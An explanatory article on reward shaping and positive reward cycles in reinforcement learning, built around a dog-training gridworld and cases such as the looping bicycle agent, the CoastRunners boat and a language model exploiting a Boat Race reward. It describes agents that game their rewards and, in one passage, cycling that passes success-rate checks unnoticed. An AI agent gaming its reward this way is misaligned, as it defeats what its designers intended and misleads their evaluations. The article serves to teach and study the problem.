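# Reward shaping and positive reward cycles in reinforcement learning

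## Rewards, policies and the practice of adding extra rewards

Reward shaping is the practice of giving a learning agent extra rewards, beyond those its task provides, to guide it towards a goal. The term comes from animal training and is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The extra rewards can make learning much faster, but they can also teach the agent a habit that nobody intended. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and keep off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit every time he moves along the path towards the door. Fido ends up in the house if he takes each biscuit as a sign that he has just done the right thing.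 But if all he wants is biscuits, he does better to keep walking back down the path, which earns him nothing, so that he can earn more biscuits by coming up it again, and he never goes in.

Fido has learned well here. His owner rewards him for steps towards the house, and he has found a way to take as many of these steps as he likes.

### A yard of nine tiles

Ho and colleagues shrink the yard to a grid of three tiles by three, small enough to work through by hand.

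| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | C (path) | D (path) | House (goal) |
| Centre | B (path) | E (garden) | garden |
| Bottom | A (start) | F1 (garden) | garden |

Fido starts at A. The owner wants him to go up, up, right, right, through B, C and D and into the house, where the walk ends. The other four tiles are garden. E is in the centre, F1 is at the bottom (numbered because F alone will stand for something else), and the two on the right-hand edge are unnamed. Fido moves one tile at a time, up, down, left or right, and cannot leave the grid, so he has two possible moves from a corner, three from the middle of an edge and four from the centre.

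Six routes lead from A to the house in four moves, but only one stays on the path. Since walking through the garden takes no longer, a reward for arriving quickly will not teach Fido to avoid the flowers. The rewards must also discourage stepping on them. The grid comes from experiments on how people train a virtual dog, first reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015).

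### States, actions and values

A reinforcement learning task is usually described as a Markov decision process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, defines one as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function.

A *state* describes the agent's situation, which for Fido is the tile he stands on. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, here a move to a neighbouring tile. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. On this grid every move succeeds, so they are all 0 or 1. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward doesn't depend on that history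 either, so a biscuit for stepping from C to D is worth as much the hundredth time as the first. Fido's pacing depends on this.

A *terminal state* ends the task. The agent cannot leave it and collects no more reward there. An *episode* is one run from the start to a terminal state, or to a time limit if the designer sets one. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) includes a test on a 20-by-20 grid, where an episode ended when the agent found the goal in the far corner or after 10,000 steps.

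A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, written π(s) = a. Even with nine tiles, there are 2,592 possible policies. Only 314 of them bring a dog from A to the house, and the rest keep him in a loop forever. The rewards have to steer the learner away from these loops.

To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward. The *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given moment on:

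G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the next step, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 a step after that. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 1, rewards count in full however late they arrive, and their sum may grow without limit, so for that case Klassen adds the assumption that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. A dog that paces between two tiles forever breaks that assumption, so on this grid it is safer to keep γ below 1.

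The *state value* V is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π]

The E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. The *action value* Q is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows π after that:

Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

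An *optimal policy* is one whose value is as high as any policy can reach, in every state at once. Writing V∗ and Q∗ for those highest values, an optimal policy picks in each state the action with the largest Q∗:

π∗(s) = argmax over a of Q∗(s, a)

There may be several, since two actions can tie.

In the grid example, Ho and colleagues consider a teacher who rewards only the step into the house and punishes every step onto a garden tile. With a reward of +1, a punishment of −1, 0 for every other step, and γ = 0.9, the best move from D is straight into the house, so V∗(D) = 1. C is one step further away, so V∗(C) = 0.9, and likewise V∗(B) = 0.81 and V∗(A) = 0.729. At A, going up has an action value of 0.729. Going right onto F1 gives an immediate reward of −1, and the best Fido can do from there is step back to A, so V∗(F1) = 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. The action value of going right is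 therefore −1 + 0.9 × 0.656, or about −0.41. The optimal policy goes up from A and follows the path to the house.

A *reward-maximising learner* is an agent that tries to make its return as large as possible. The standard reinforcement learning algorithms are all of this kind. They differ in how they estimate V or Q, but the difference hardly matters for most of what follows, because a loop that yields a net reward increases the return whichever algorithm finds it.

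### Why a reward at the goal is slow to teach

With these rewards, the optimal policy is already the one the owner wants. Extra rewards may still be useful because the agent starts with no information about where the house is, and a reward that comes only at the end gives it almost nothing to learn from on the way.

Take Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps a table with one guess for each state and action. After a move from s to s′ that brought reward r, it corrects the guess for that move:

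Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how large a correction to make. Suppose that the table starts with zeros everywhere and that the garden carries no penalty, so only the step into the house has a reward. Then every correction before Fido first reaches the house is zero, and the table stays the same however long he wanders. When he does get in, only the entry for his last step changes. If he then walks straight up the path repeatedly, the nonzero entries extend back one tile per walk, and the entry for going up from A first changes on the fourth walk.

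None of this matters much on nine tiles. A dog who chooses among his available moves at random gets from A to the house in 18 moves on average, against the four he needs. Larger tasks can be far worse. For example, a corridor might have twenty doors, each with two handles, one of which sends the agent back to the beginning. An agent that picks handles at random needs about a million attempts on average to get through, and each further door doubles that number. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains that an agent must reach the goal at least once before it can find the best way there, and that this first success may take a time exponential in the size of the task if the initial Q-values are too low. In theory, a suitable learner still gets there eventually. Rewards this rare are called *sparse*, and the natural remedy is to add more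 along the way.

### Skinner's pigeons and dogs

Animal trainers faced the same difficulty long before. A trainer who waits for a pigeon to bowl a ball before feeding it will have nothing to reward. In psychology, *shaping* means rewarding behaviour that comes a little closer to the target, withholding the reward from behaviour that does not, and gradually raising the standard. Fernandez (2020), in *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, gives the textbook definition, "differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response", and traces the first use of the word to "How to Teach Animals", a 1951 article by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner.

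The practice of shaping is a few years older than the word, though perhaps not as old as computer scientists tend to say. Harutyunyan and colleagues date the idea at least to Skinner's 1938 book and say he discovered that he had to reward any movement towards a lever to get a rat to push it. The book does discuss successive approximation, but according to the psychologist Gail Peterson, in *A day of great illumination* (2004), Skinner first shaped an animal's behaviour by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to knock a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak in a Minneapolis flour mill. In *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Peterson reports that an apparatus delivered the rats' rewards, and that Skinner conceded some forty years later that he had not shaped lever pressing in the way an early paper of his implied, but had only been sure it would work.

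The 1951 article explains how to train a dog to lift its head. The trainer sights a horizontal line on the far wall and rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line. Once the dog does this more often, the trainer picks a higher line and rewards the dog only when its head rises above that one. Skinner had apparently not tried this on a dog. When a writer for *LOOK* magazine brought him a Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall, he taped stripes to the wall and rewarded her for jumping to higher and higher stripes. She was running up the wall within twenty minutes. Peterson adds that Skinner was lucky with the breed, since Dalmatians jump anyway.

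### Adding F to R

Reinforcement learning took over the word and turned it into a sum. The designer leaves the states, actions and transition probabilities as they are and replaces the task's reward R with

R′ = R + F

where F, the *shaping reward*, is an extra number for each transition. The agent learns on R′. The designer then takes the policy it has learned and uses it on the original task, where only R counts. On the grid, F might be a biscuit for each of the moves A to B, B to C and C to D. Fido's table now starts to change on his first correct step, long before he has seen the inside of the house. Early work on robots used the idea to pass on expertise: Harutyunyan and colleagues cite a system from 1997 that translated an expert's instructions into rewards for a real robot while it carried out its task.

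In Skinner's shaping, the trainer keeps raising the standard, so a height that earned food a minute ago earns nothing now. Fauna, a wary sheep in the study by Fernandez, did only enough to meet the current standard. When her trainer rewarded her (at that stage, by going away) for standing within 3 metres, or within 1.5, she typically came that close and no closer. A simple F, however, has no trainer to raise the standard. It is a fixed function of the transition, so it rewards the step from B to C every time, however often the agent has taken that step before and whatever it did in between. This is why the owner's biscuits can keep a reward-maximising dog out of the house, even though they look like ordinary good dog training.

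Wiewiora warns that arbitrary shaping rewards may lead the learner to settle on a policy that is optimal when those rewards are counted but poor at the task itself. More training may help an agent that has not yet learned, but it does not fix this problem, because the better the agent learns R′, the more closely it pursues the wrong target.

Some choices of F are trivially harmless. An F that is zero everywhere changes nothing. An F that copies R doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it is zero wherever R is zero, so Fido has no more information at A than before. A useful F has to supply rewards where the task has none, and those rewards might make some other behaviour more attractive than the one the designer wants. So which F can a designer add without changing the best behaviour?

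*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which added rewards F leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. The designer can assign any number to each state. For each transition, F is then the new state's number multiplied by the discount factor, minus the old state's number. The paper also proves that no other form of F guarantees policy invariance if the designer knows nothing else about the task. It traces several known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form, which a biscuit for every step towards the door also lacks.

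## Positive reward cycles and when an agent prefers them to the goal

Fido's walk up the path for a biscuit and back down for nothing is a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of actions that leads back to its starting state and yields a net positive reward on the way. Ho and colleagues, who take the idea from Ng, Harada and Russell, discount the rewards within the loop. If its n steps bring the rewards r₁ to rₙ, it is a positive reward cycle when

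r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ > 0

In a cycle, the agent returns to the same state, and a state includes everything that affects what happens next. If Fido eats a bone on tile E and then returns to E, he is on the same tile but in a different state, because the bone is gone. So a reward that he can collect only once cannot be part of a cycle.

The discounted sum also depends on where the cycle starts. Suppose the owner gives +1 for the step from C to D and −1 for the step back. At γ = 0.9, the round trip is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to a dog that starts at C, and −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 to a dog that starts at D. Pacing between the two tiles is therefore a positive reward cycle at C. But pacing forever from C is worth only about 0.53, while walking to D and then into the house, for +1 each, is worth 1.9. To predict whether the agent will keep repeating a positive cycle, one has to compare the value of doing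 so with the value of going to the goal.

### The value of going round for ever

Let L be the discounted sum for one lap of n steps. The second lap brings the same rewards n steps later, so from the start it is worth γⁿL. The third is worth γ²ⁿL, and so on. The value W of going round for ever is

W = L + γⁿL + γ²ⁿL + … = L / (1 − γⁿ)

Now suppose that the agent could get H by leaving the loop and heading for the goal. If it does k laps first and then leaves, its return is

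W + γ^(kn) × (H − W)

The factor γ^(kn) shrinks with every lap. If W is larger than H, each lap raises the return toward W, and the agent does best never to stop. If H is larger, each lap lowers the return, and the agent should leave at once. Without a time limit, the agent never does better by going round a few times and then finishing.

Whether the total reward from a cycle is unbounded depends on discounting and time limits. With γ below 1, the return is always finite. If no single reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. A large enough reward at the goal will therefore always make leaving the loop the better choice. With γ = 1 and no time limit, k laps followed by the goal bring kL + H, which grows without bound as k grows. No finite goal reward is then large enough, because the agent can always earn more by doing another lap first. For the same reason,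 there is no best policy among those that reach the goal.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of an agent that navigates a grid with a limited view, calculates the undiscounted and discounted totals for a bonus that rewards every gain in closeness to the goal and has no penalty for moving away. On any closed loop the gains equal the losses, so half of all the movement towards and away from the goal earns a bonus. The undiscounted total grows in proportion to the number of laps. The discounted total cannot exceed the gains of one lap divided by 1 − γⁿ, where n is the number of actions in a lap. An agent that shuttles between two neighbouring cells gains about 0.118 a lap, and each lap takes six actions because the agent has to turn round. At γ = 0.99, repeating the lap indefinitely multiplies that gain by about 17, to about 2.0, which is of the same order as the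 discounted return for reaching the goal.

### A loop through the flowerbed

Suppose that Fido's owner now judges every step he takes. She gives him +1 for a step forward on the path, for a step out of the garden onto the path and for entering the house, and −1 for any other step. Each of these judgements is sensible by itself.

From B, Fido can go up to C (+1), right to D (+1), down into the flowers at E (−1) and left back to B (+1). Each four-step loop earns a net reward of +2, even though he tramples the flowers every time.

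D is the natural place to compare the loop with the house, because the house is one step away. Starting from D, the lap begins with the punishment:

L = −1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 1.439

W = 1.439 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 1.439 / 0.3439 ≈ 4.18

Entering the house is worth 1. A reward-maximising dog with γ = 0.9 therefore reaches the doorstep and goes back down into the flowerbed instead of entering, and he does the same every time he returns to the doorstep.

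For other discount factors, the loop is better than the house when γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ is greater than 2, which happens when γ is above about 0.74. Below that, the dog goes into the house. Ho and colleagues point out that the learner must value the future enough for later rewards to offset an earlier punishment. On this grid, that requires a γ above about 0.54, the point above which the discounted rewards for one lap from D have a positive sum. Between 0.54 and 0.74, the loop is a positive reward cycle, but the dog still prefers the house.

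The owner can fix her rewards by making the house worth more than the loop, which at γ = 0.9 requires a house reward above 4.18. She can also leave the house reward at 1 and increase the penalty for stepping from D into the garden. The rest of the lap is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439 from D, so the loop is worth less than the house once the penalty exceeds about 2.1. The table shows how both thresholds depend on γ.

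| γ | House reward needed (garden penalty 1) | Garden penalty needed at D (house reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 4.18 | 2.10 |
| 0.95 | 9.22 | 2.52 |
| 0.99 | 49.2 | 2.90 |
| 0.999 | 499 | 2.99 |

The reward needed to make the dog prefer the house to the loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because each lap nets 2 points in four steps, making the loop worth roughly 0.5/(1 − γ). A penalty of 3 on the way back is enough for any discount factor, because it cancels the three rewards on the rest of the lap. An owner who doesn't know her dog's discount factor should therefore increase the penalty rather than the house reward. Potential-based shaping applies such penalties throughout a task.

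A teacher can always remove a cycle by giving smaller rewards for the intermediate steps, an option Ho and colleagues also mention. If the reward for reaching the house and the garden penalty are both 1, rewards below about 0.55 for each path step and for leaving the garden are enough at γ = 0.9. Rewards of a third or less are enough at any γ, because three of them add up to no more than the penalty.

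The analysis so far assumes, as Ho and colleagues do, that Fido cares only about his owner's feedback. They note, though, that a dog might also dislike unnecessary walking. If each step takes effort, that effort counts as negative reward, and at γ = 0.9 an effort of about 0.35 per step would be enough to make the house the better choice. Looking for cycles in the shaping reward F alone would therefore be a mistake, since the agent maximises R + F, and the task's own penalties may cancel the reward that F gives for a loop.

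### Going round first and finishing last

Without a time limit, an agent should either never loop or never stop, but a time limit can make it best to loop for a while and then finish. Suppose that the owner ends every walk after eight steps and that Fido does not discount future rewards. The direct route earns him 4. Ho and colleagues point out that he also has time to go up, up, right, down, left, up, right and right, which takes him once through the flowers and then into the house. This route earns him 6. With a limit of 100 steps, he can complete 24 laps and still enter the house on the last step, for a total of 52.

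To do this, Fido must know how much time is left, because he comes to D twenty-five times and has to turn away on the first twenty-four visits and go in on the last. If his policy depends only on the tile he is standing on, he has to do the same thing at D every time. He then circles until the owner stops him, which earns him 50, still far more than 4.

Cycling is harder to detect when the agent knows how much time is left in the episode. The agent can repeat the cycle and still reach the goal in every episode, so an evaluator who measures only the success rate would find a perfect record. The evaluator would have to check the length of the episodes or the side effects of the cycling.

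### A bicycle, a ball and a boat

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They recognised that their reward function favoured this.

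A bicycle can't step backwards, so it circles where a dog could pace back and forth. If the goal is far away, a lap of radius r takes the rider 2r closer and then 2r further away. Each lap therefore included some 40 to 100 metres of rewarded progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away again.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with the goal beyond the last. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the step into the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward gives +2 and a step back −1, so going back and forth nets 1 each time. His example has no discounting, so an agent that repeats this long enough earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal. With a discount factor below about 0.995, an agent at the last position would enter the goal instead. Without the bonus, going forward and back gives −2, so a bonus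 below 2 would not have created a positive cycle.

Ng, Harada and Russell report another case from the same period, in which designers rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. This loop is much shorter than the bicycle's, and it brings the agent no nearer to the other team's goal. The reward looked reasonable because a player has to touch the ball to score, but it did not depend on whether a touch helped the team score.

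In the third case, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its laps to hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

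The cycle depends on the targets reappearing. If a target stayed down after the boat hit it, the environment would be in a different state when the boat returned to the same place, and the agent would have to continue along the course to find more points.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. OpenAI's evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that finishing the course was not optimal. The agent scored more by circling than anyone can score by completing the course normally, but nobody showed that this particular circle was the best policy. Calling the points a *shaping* reward is also slightly loose. The designers wanted the agent to win the race, but the points were its only reward and were not added to a reward for winning.

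### Rewards written by a language model

Designers now sometimes ask a language model to write the reward function, and the same mistake has occurred there too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write extra rewards as a short program, based on a description of the task. They then trained an agent on these rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key in a small grid, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. Agents trained without the extra rewards reached the goal in only 2.3 per cent of episodes.

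One of the generated programs gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to collect a large total by walking in circles, and it reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. They trained at γ = 0.99, where a reward of 0.02 on every step for ever has a discounted value of 2. An agent that has to turn as often as it walks forward still gets about 1. The reward for completing the task is at most 1, and the agent gets it only after dealing with the key and the door.

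Most programs did better than this one. The model's first attempts averaged 58.3 per cent success. The standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points between programs, but only 0.3 between repeated training runs on the same program. Training for 50 per cent more episodes barely changed the average (57.9 per cent). Neither chance variation in training nor too little training explains this pattern.

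Wang and colleagues also tried to detect the fault automatically. After a short trial run, their system issues a warning if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20 per cent, and the language model then revises its program. With up to three rounds of revision, average success on DoorKey rose to 97.6 per cent. It is unclear how much the warning contributed. Without it, revision using a list of common mistakes to avoid and the raw training figures reached 87.6 per cent, and the difference is within the noise. When the researchers included the same advice in the first request, revision brought no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

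The warning can also be wrong, because an agent that has begun to collect sensible bonuses but has not yet learned to finish will also show high reward and low success. In a small test on another task, with three runs per condition, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when the researchers removed the detector. High reward with few successes is a good reason to watch what the agent is doing, but it does not prove that the agent has found a cycle.

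### Faults that resemble a cycle

An agent may avoid its goal even when cycles are not the cause. Suppose that Fido's owner gives him 0.2 for every step until the walk ends. At γ = 0.9, walking forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so he will not go into the house for a reward of 1. By the definition above, every loop in the yard is a positive reward cycle, but Fido would earn just as much on an endless straight road, where he never returned to the same place, because he gets the bonus for every step. Penalising him for the way back therefore won't solve the problem. His owner has to drop the bonus or make the reward for arriving greater than the value of the bonuses he gives up by ending the walk. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish repeated bonuses, which can favour longer episodes, from a bonus the agent can collect only once.

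The same fault appears when a designer rewards an agent for progress it has already made. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long visual tasks, tracks progress with a score between 0 and 1. It calls a reward *loop-neutral* if the undiscounted rewards around every closed sequence of scores add up to zero, so that an agent gains nothing by losing progress and regaining it. A reward equal to the current score fails this test because an agent that stays where it is receives the same amount again at each step. Over ten steps, an agent that stays at 0.8 and never finishes collects 8, while one that climbs evenly from 0.1 to a full score of 1 collects 5.5.

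Penalties can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that Fido receives −1 for every step before the house and +1 for the step into the house, and that a hole in the hedge at A lets him out into the street in a single step, also with a reward of −1. The walk to the house is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729, or about −1.98. Leaving through the hole is worth −1, so he leaves. Every loop in this yard loses reward, so there is no positive reward cycle, but Fido still learns the wrong behaviour. He would prefer the house only if the reward for entering it exceeded about 2.35.

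Wang and colleagues note that a one-time milestone bonus avoids repeated collection but may still change which route the agent prefers. For example, the simpler rewards were +1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile and 0 otherwise. If a bone worth 4 is added in the bottom right-hand corner, Fido can cut through the garden, eat the bone and still be home in four steps. This route is worth about 1.62 to him, against 0.73 for the path, so he crosses the garden once and then goes into the house.

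These cases need different fixes, so the designer should watch the agent before changing its rewards. If the agent retraces its steps to collect a reward again, the designer should check whether it can move back without a penalty. If it just lingers, it is probably earning reward for time spent.

### Why a weak learner may miss the loop

The loop through the flowerbed begins with a punishment, so a short-sighted dog will not take it. If Fido looks only one step ahead from D, he compares +1 for the house with −1 for the garden and goes into the house. At γ = 0.9, two steps through the flowers are worth −0.1 and three are worth 0.71. He must look four steps ahead before the loop, at 1.44, looks better than the house. A dog with no foresight takes the +1 available on each tile and walks straight home, as his owner intended.

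Learning the task can itself lead an agent to discover the loop. Suppose Fido uses Q-learning and has learned the path properly, so he values B at 2.71, the return from walking on through C and D into the house. Stepping out of the flowers from E to B is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.71, or about 3.44. Stepping into them from D is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3.44, or about 2.1, which is already twice the value of the house. To learn this, Fido has to try stepping into the flowers again, even though it went badly before. If he explores very little, he may never do so, and his owner may conclude that her rewards are sound.

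Some cycles also take skill to exploit. The boat had to reach its three targets just as they reappeared, and a less skilled agent might have earned less in the lagoon than on the course. Good behaviour from a weak or briefly trained agent is therefore poor evidence of how a better one will behave with the same rewards. The designer can check nine tiles for cycles, but in a large task she may not discover one until an agent finds it.

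This argument applies to agents that try to maximize their reward, which more capable agents don't necessarily do. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on Boat Race, a small gridworld based on the same problem as CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to go round a track, but it can collect the visible reward by moving back and forth over one part of the track. A hidden score measures real progress. The Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, exploited the visible reward and got a hidden score of −9.06. It scored 21.96 when told to complete laps. The Thinking version, which reasons at length before it acts, scored 48.42 without any description of the task.

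If all these models had been maximising the visible reward, the better reasoner would probably have found the exploit at least as easily. The study's explanation is that capable models worked out the intended task from the layout of the grid. If so, the Thinking model did better because it treated the rewards as only part of the evidence about what to do.

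## Feedback as reward to collect and feedback as a verdict on an action

An agent that treats rewards as evidence about what to do needs a different learning rule from one that tries to collect them. Ho and colleagues give a rule for each, so one can work out how two dogs, each following a different rule, would behave after training with the same biscuits and scoldings. Ho and colleagues leave open whether real dogs and children follow either rule.

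### Two learning rules

Let f be the owner's mark for a move, a number from −1 (the worst punishment) to 1 (the best reward). The reward-maximising learner treats these marks as its rewards, so it picks the action with the largest Q:

Q(s, a) = f + max over π of E[γf′ + γ²f″ + …]

Here f′ and f″ are the marks for the next two moves under policy π.

The action-feedback learner treats a mark as a verdict on the move it has just made. In their 2015 version, Ho and colleagues define the correctness j of an action as simply the mark for it:

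j(s, a) = f

The learner picks the action with the largest j. It needs no discount factor because it doesn't sum anything over time. Ho's thesis on the same experiments, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, sets j to zero for every action at the start.

In the 2019 version, the learner tries to infer the teacher's target policy, T, from all the marks so far. It does this with Bayes' rule:

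P(T | marks) ∝ P(T) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, T) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, T) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(T) is the probability the learner assigns to T before any feedback, and each other factor is the probability that a teacher with target T would give that mark for that action. In each state, the learner adds up the probabilities of the policies that choose each action and picks the action with the highest total.

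The result depends on the learner's model of how a teacher gives marks. Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve, in which a mark of f has likelihood 1/(1 + e^(−kf)) if the action was the target action and 1/(1 + e^(kf)) if it was not. A higher k means the teacher is assumed to distinguish more sharply between right and wrong actions. At k = 2, the value they plot, a full reward (f = 1) has a likelihood of 0.88 after a right action and 0.12 after a wrong one. A mark of zero is equally likely after either, so it has no effect on the learner's estimate. Each mark multiplies the odds that an action is the target, relative to any other action in that state, by e^(kf), which is about 7.4 for a full reward at k = 2.

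In the grid comparison, every policy is equally likely at the start, so a mark on one tile gives the learner no information about the right move on any other.

### The same marks for both dogs

This example uses the marks that produced the loop through the flowerbed, where the owner judged every move as +1 or −1. Both dogs choose the same move on A, B and C, so both walk up the path to the doorstep. The table shows what happens there, with γ = 0.9 for the maximiser and, for the other dog, k = 2 and one mark for each move.

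| Move from D | Mark | Q for the maximiser | Probability of being the target action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the house | +1 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Down, into the flowers | −1 | 4.18 | 0.02 |
| Left, back to C | −1 | 3.29 | 0.02 |

The dog that treats feedback as a verdict on its actions enters the house. For the dog that maximises reward, entering the house is the worst of the three moves, and even walking back down the path is worth more than three times as much. Ho and colleagues find the same difference between the two kinds of learner when they reward every correct action and punish every incorrect one.

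They also prove that a teacher cannot avoid this problem by waiting longer. If the marks stay fixed and some loop that departs from the target policy is worth more than following it, a maximiser can never learn the target from those marks. This is because a maximiser settles on whichever policy is worth most from every state, and such a loop means that the target is not that policy.

The marks don't fit the action-feedback learner perfectly either. From E, the owner rewards both the step up to D and the step left to B, because either one gets the dog out of the flowers. In the bottom right-hand corner, she punishes both possible moves. Ho assumes in the thesis that a teacher never rewards an incorrect action, so no single target action is consistent with two rewards at E. Every policy then has probability zero, and Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero. The smooth curve of 2019 avoids this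 by giving the two ways out of E a probability of about 0.49 each.

### Marks only for the house and the flowerbeds

The owner now goes back to the simpler rewards of +1 for the house, −1 for each garden tile and 0 otherwise. A reward-maximising agent with γ = 0.9 learns the path from these rewards.

The action-feedback dog does worse. He goes from A to B, because the other move brings a punishment, and he goes from D into the house. At B, however, going on to C and going back to A both have a mark of zero, and at C he faces the same tie between D and B. He stays out of the flowers, but he has no reason to walk towards the house rather than away from it. If he breaks these ties at random every time, he takes ten moves on average to get home, instead of the four he needs. If he settles each tie once and sticks to it, there is a three in four chance that he will walk back and forth on the path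 for ever.

Ho and colleagues conclude that this dog has too little information to infer the target policy, which is right if he initially considers every policy equally likely. Suppose instead that he rules out from the start any policy that would not get him from A to the house. Going back from B or C would create a loop, so he has already ruled that out, and the punishments rule out the garden. If he trusts the punishments completely, only the path is left. The same limited feedback can therefore be enough for an action-feedback learner that already knows where it should end up.

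### When the two learners agree

The learners differ only in the terms that come after f. If nothing follows the present choice, those terms vanish and Q equals j. Ho and colleagues therefore say that one cannot tell the two learners apart in a task with a single choice, such as pressing a particular lever once. An experiment that asks people to reward one-off choices will not show whether they mean their rewards as incentives or as verdicts.

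The terms also vanish at γ = 0, when the maximiser counts only the present mark. A dog with no foresight can therefore behave exactly as if he understood his owner's marks as verdicts, without understanding anything about her. That is why he went straight home despite the loop. With marks only for the house and the flowerbeds, he gets stuck on the same ties at B and C.

The agreement is exact for the 2015 rule. The Bayesian rule can differ from it when an owner marks the same move many times, because each mark multiplies the odds, so the marks for an action add up. Suppose one action has received ten mild rewards of 0.2 and another a single reward of 1. The totals are 2 and 1, so a Bayesian learner with no prior preference picks the first action. A maximiser with γ = 0 estimates the typical mark for each, 0.2 and 1, and picks the second. Which choice is right depends on whether the owner's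 mild praise means that the move was only partly right or that she was less excited about it.

### TAMER and positive circuits

Before Ho's work, computer scientists had used the γ = 0 case in programs that a person trains by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The best known is TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced in 2009. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes its three parts.

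People take time to react, so TAMER first spreads the credit for each key press over the last few moves, according to how long people usually take to respond. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds, as in one TAMER experiment, and a press comes 0.25 seconds after the agent begins a new move, 60 per cent of the credit goes to the previous move. TAMER then fits a model that predicts the person's feedback for any state and action, including those the person has not yet judged. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It never adds up predictions for later steps, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop to accumulate positive feedback.

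In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone found that every earlier program that learned from human reward had discounted future feedback more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. Nobody had pointed out this trend, and TAMER was at one end of it. Most of the discount factors, some of which Knox and Stone had to get by writing to the researchers, were between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.13 of its full value.

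Knox and Stone suspected that these choices had protected the programs from positive reward cycles, which they call *positive circuits*. Trainers tend to give more reward than punishment, so a task that ends at a goal is likely to contain some loop with a positive total reward. Knox and Stone tested this in two ways.

In the first experiment, they took the feedback of 19 people who had trained TAMER on mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each person's feedback and used its predictions as the reward for new agents, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car still short of the top when time ran out, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents had still learned to collect reward, since with every model they collected more predicted reward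 per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Many agents at γ = 1 also drove well early in training and then got much worse quite suddenly, as one would expect if they needed practice to discover the loop.

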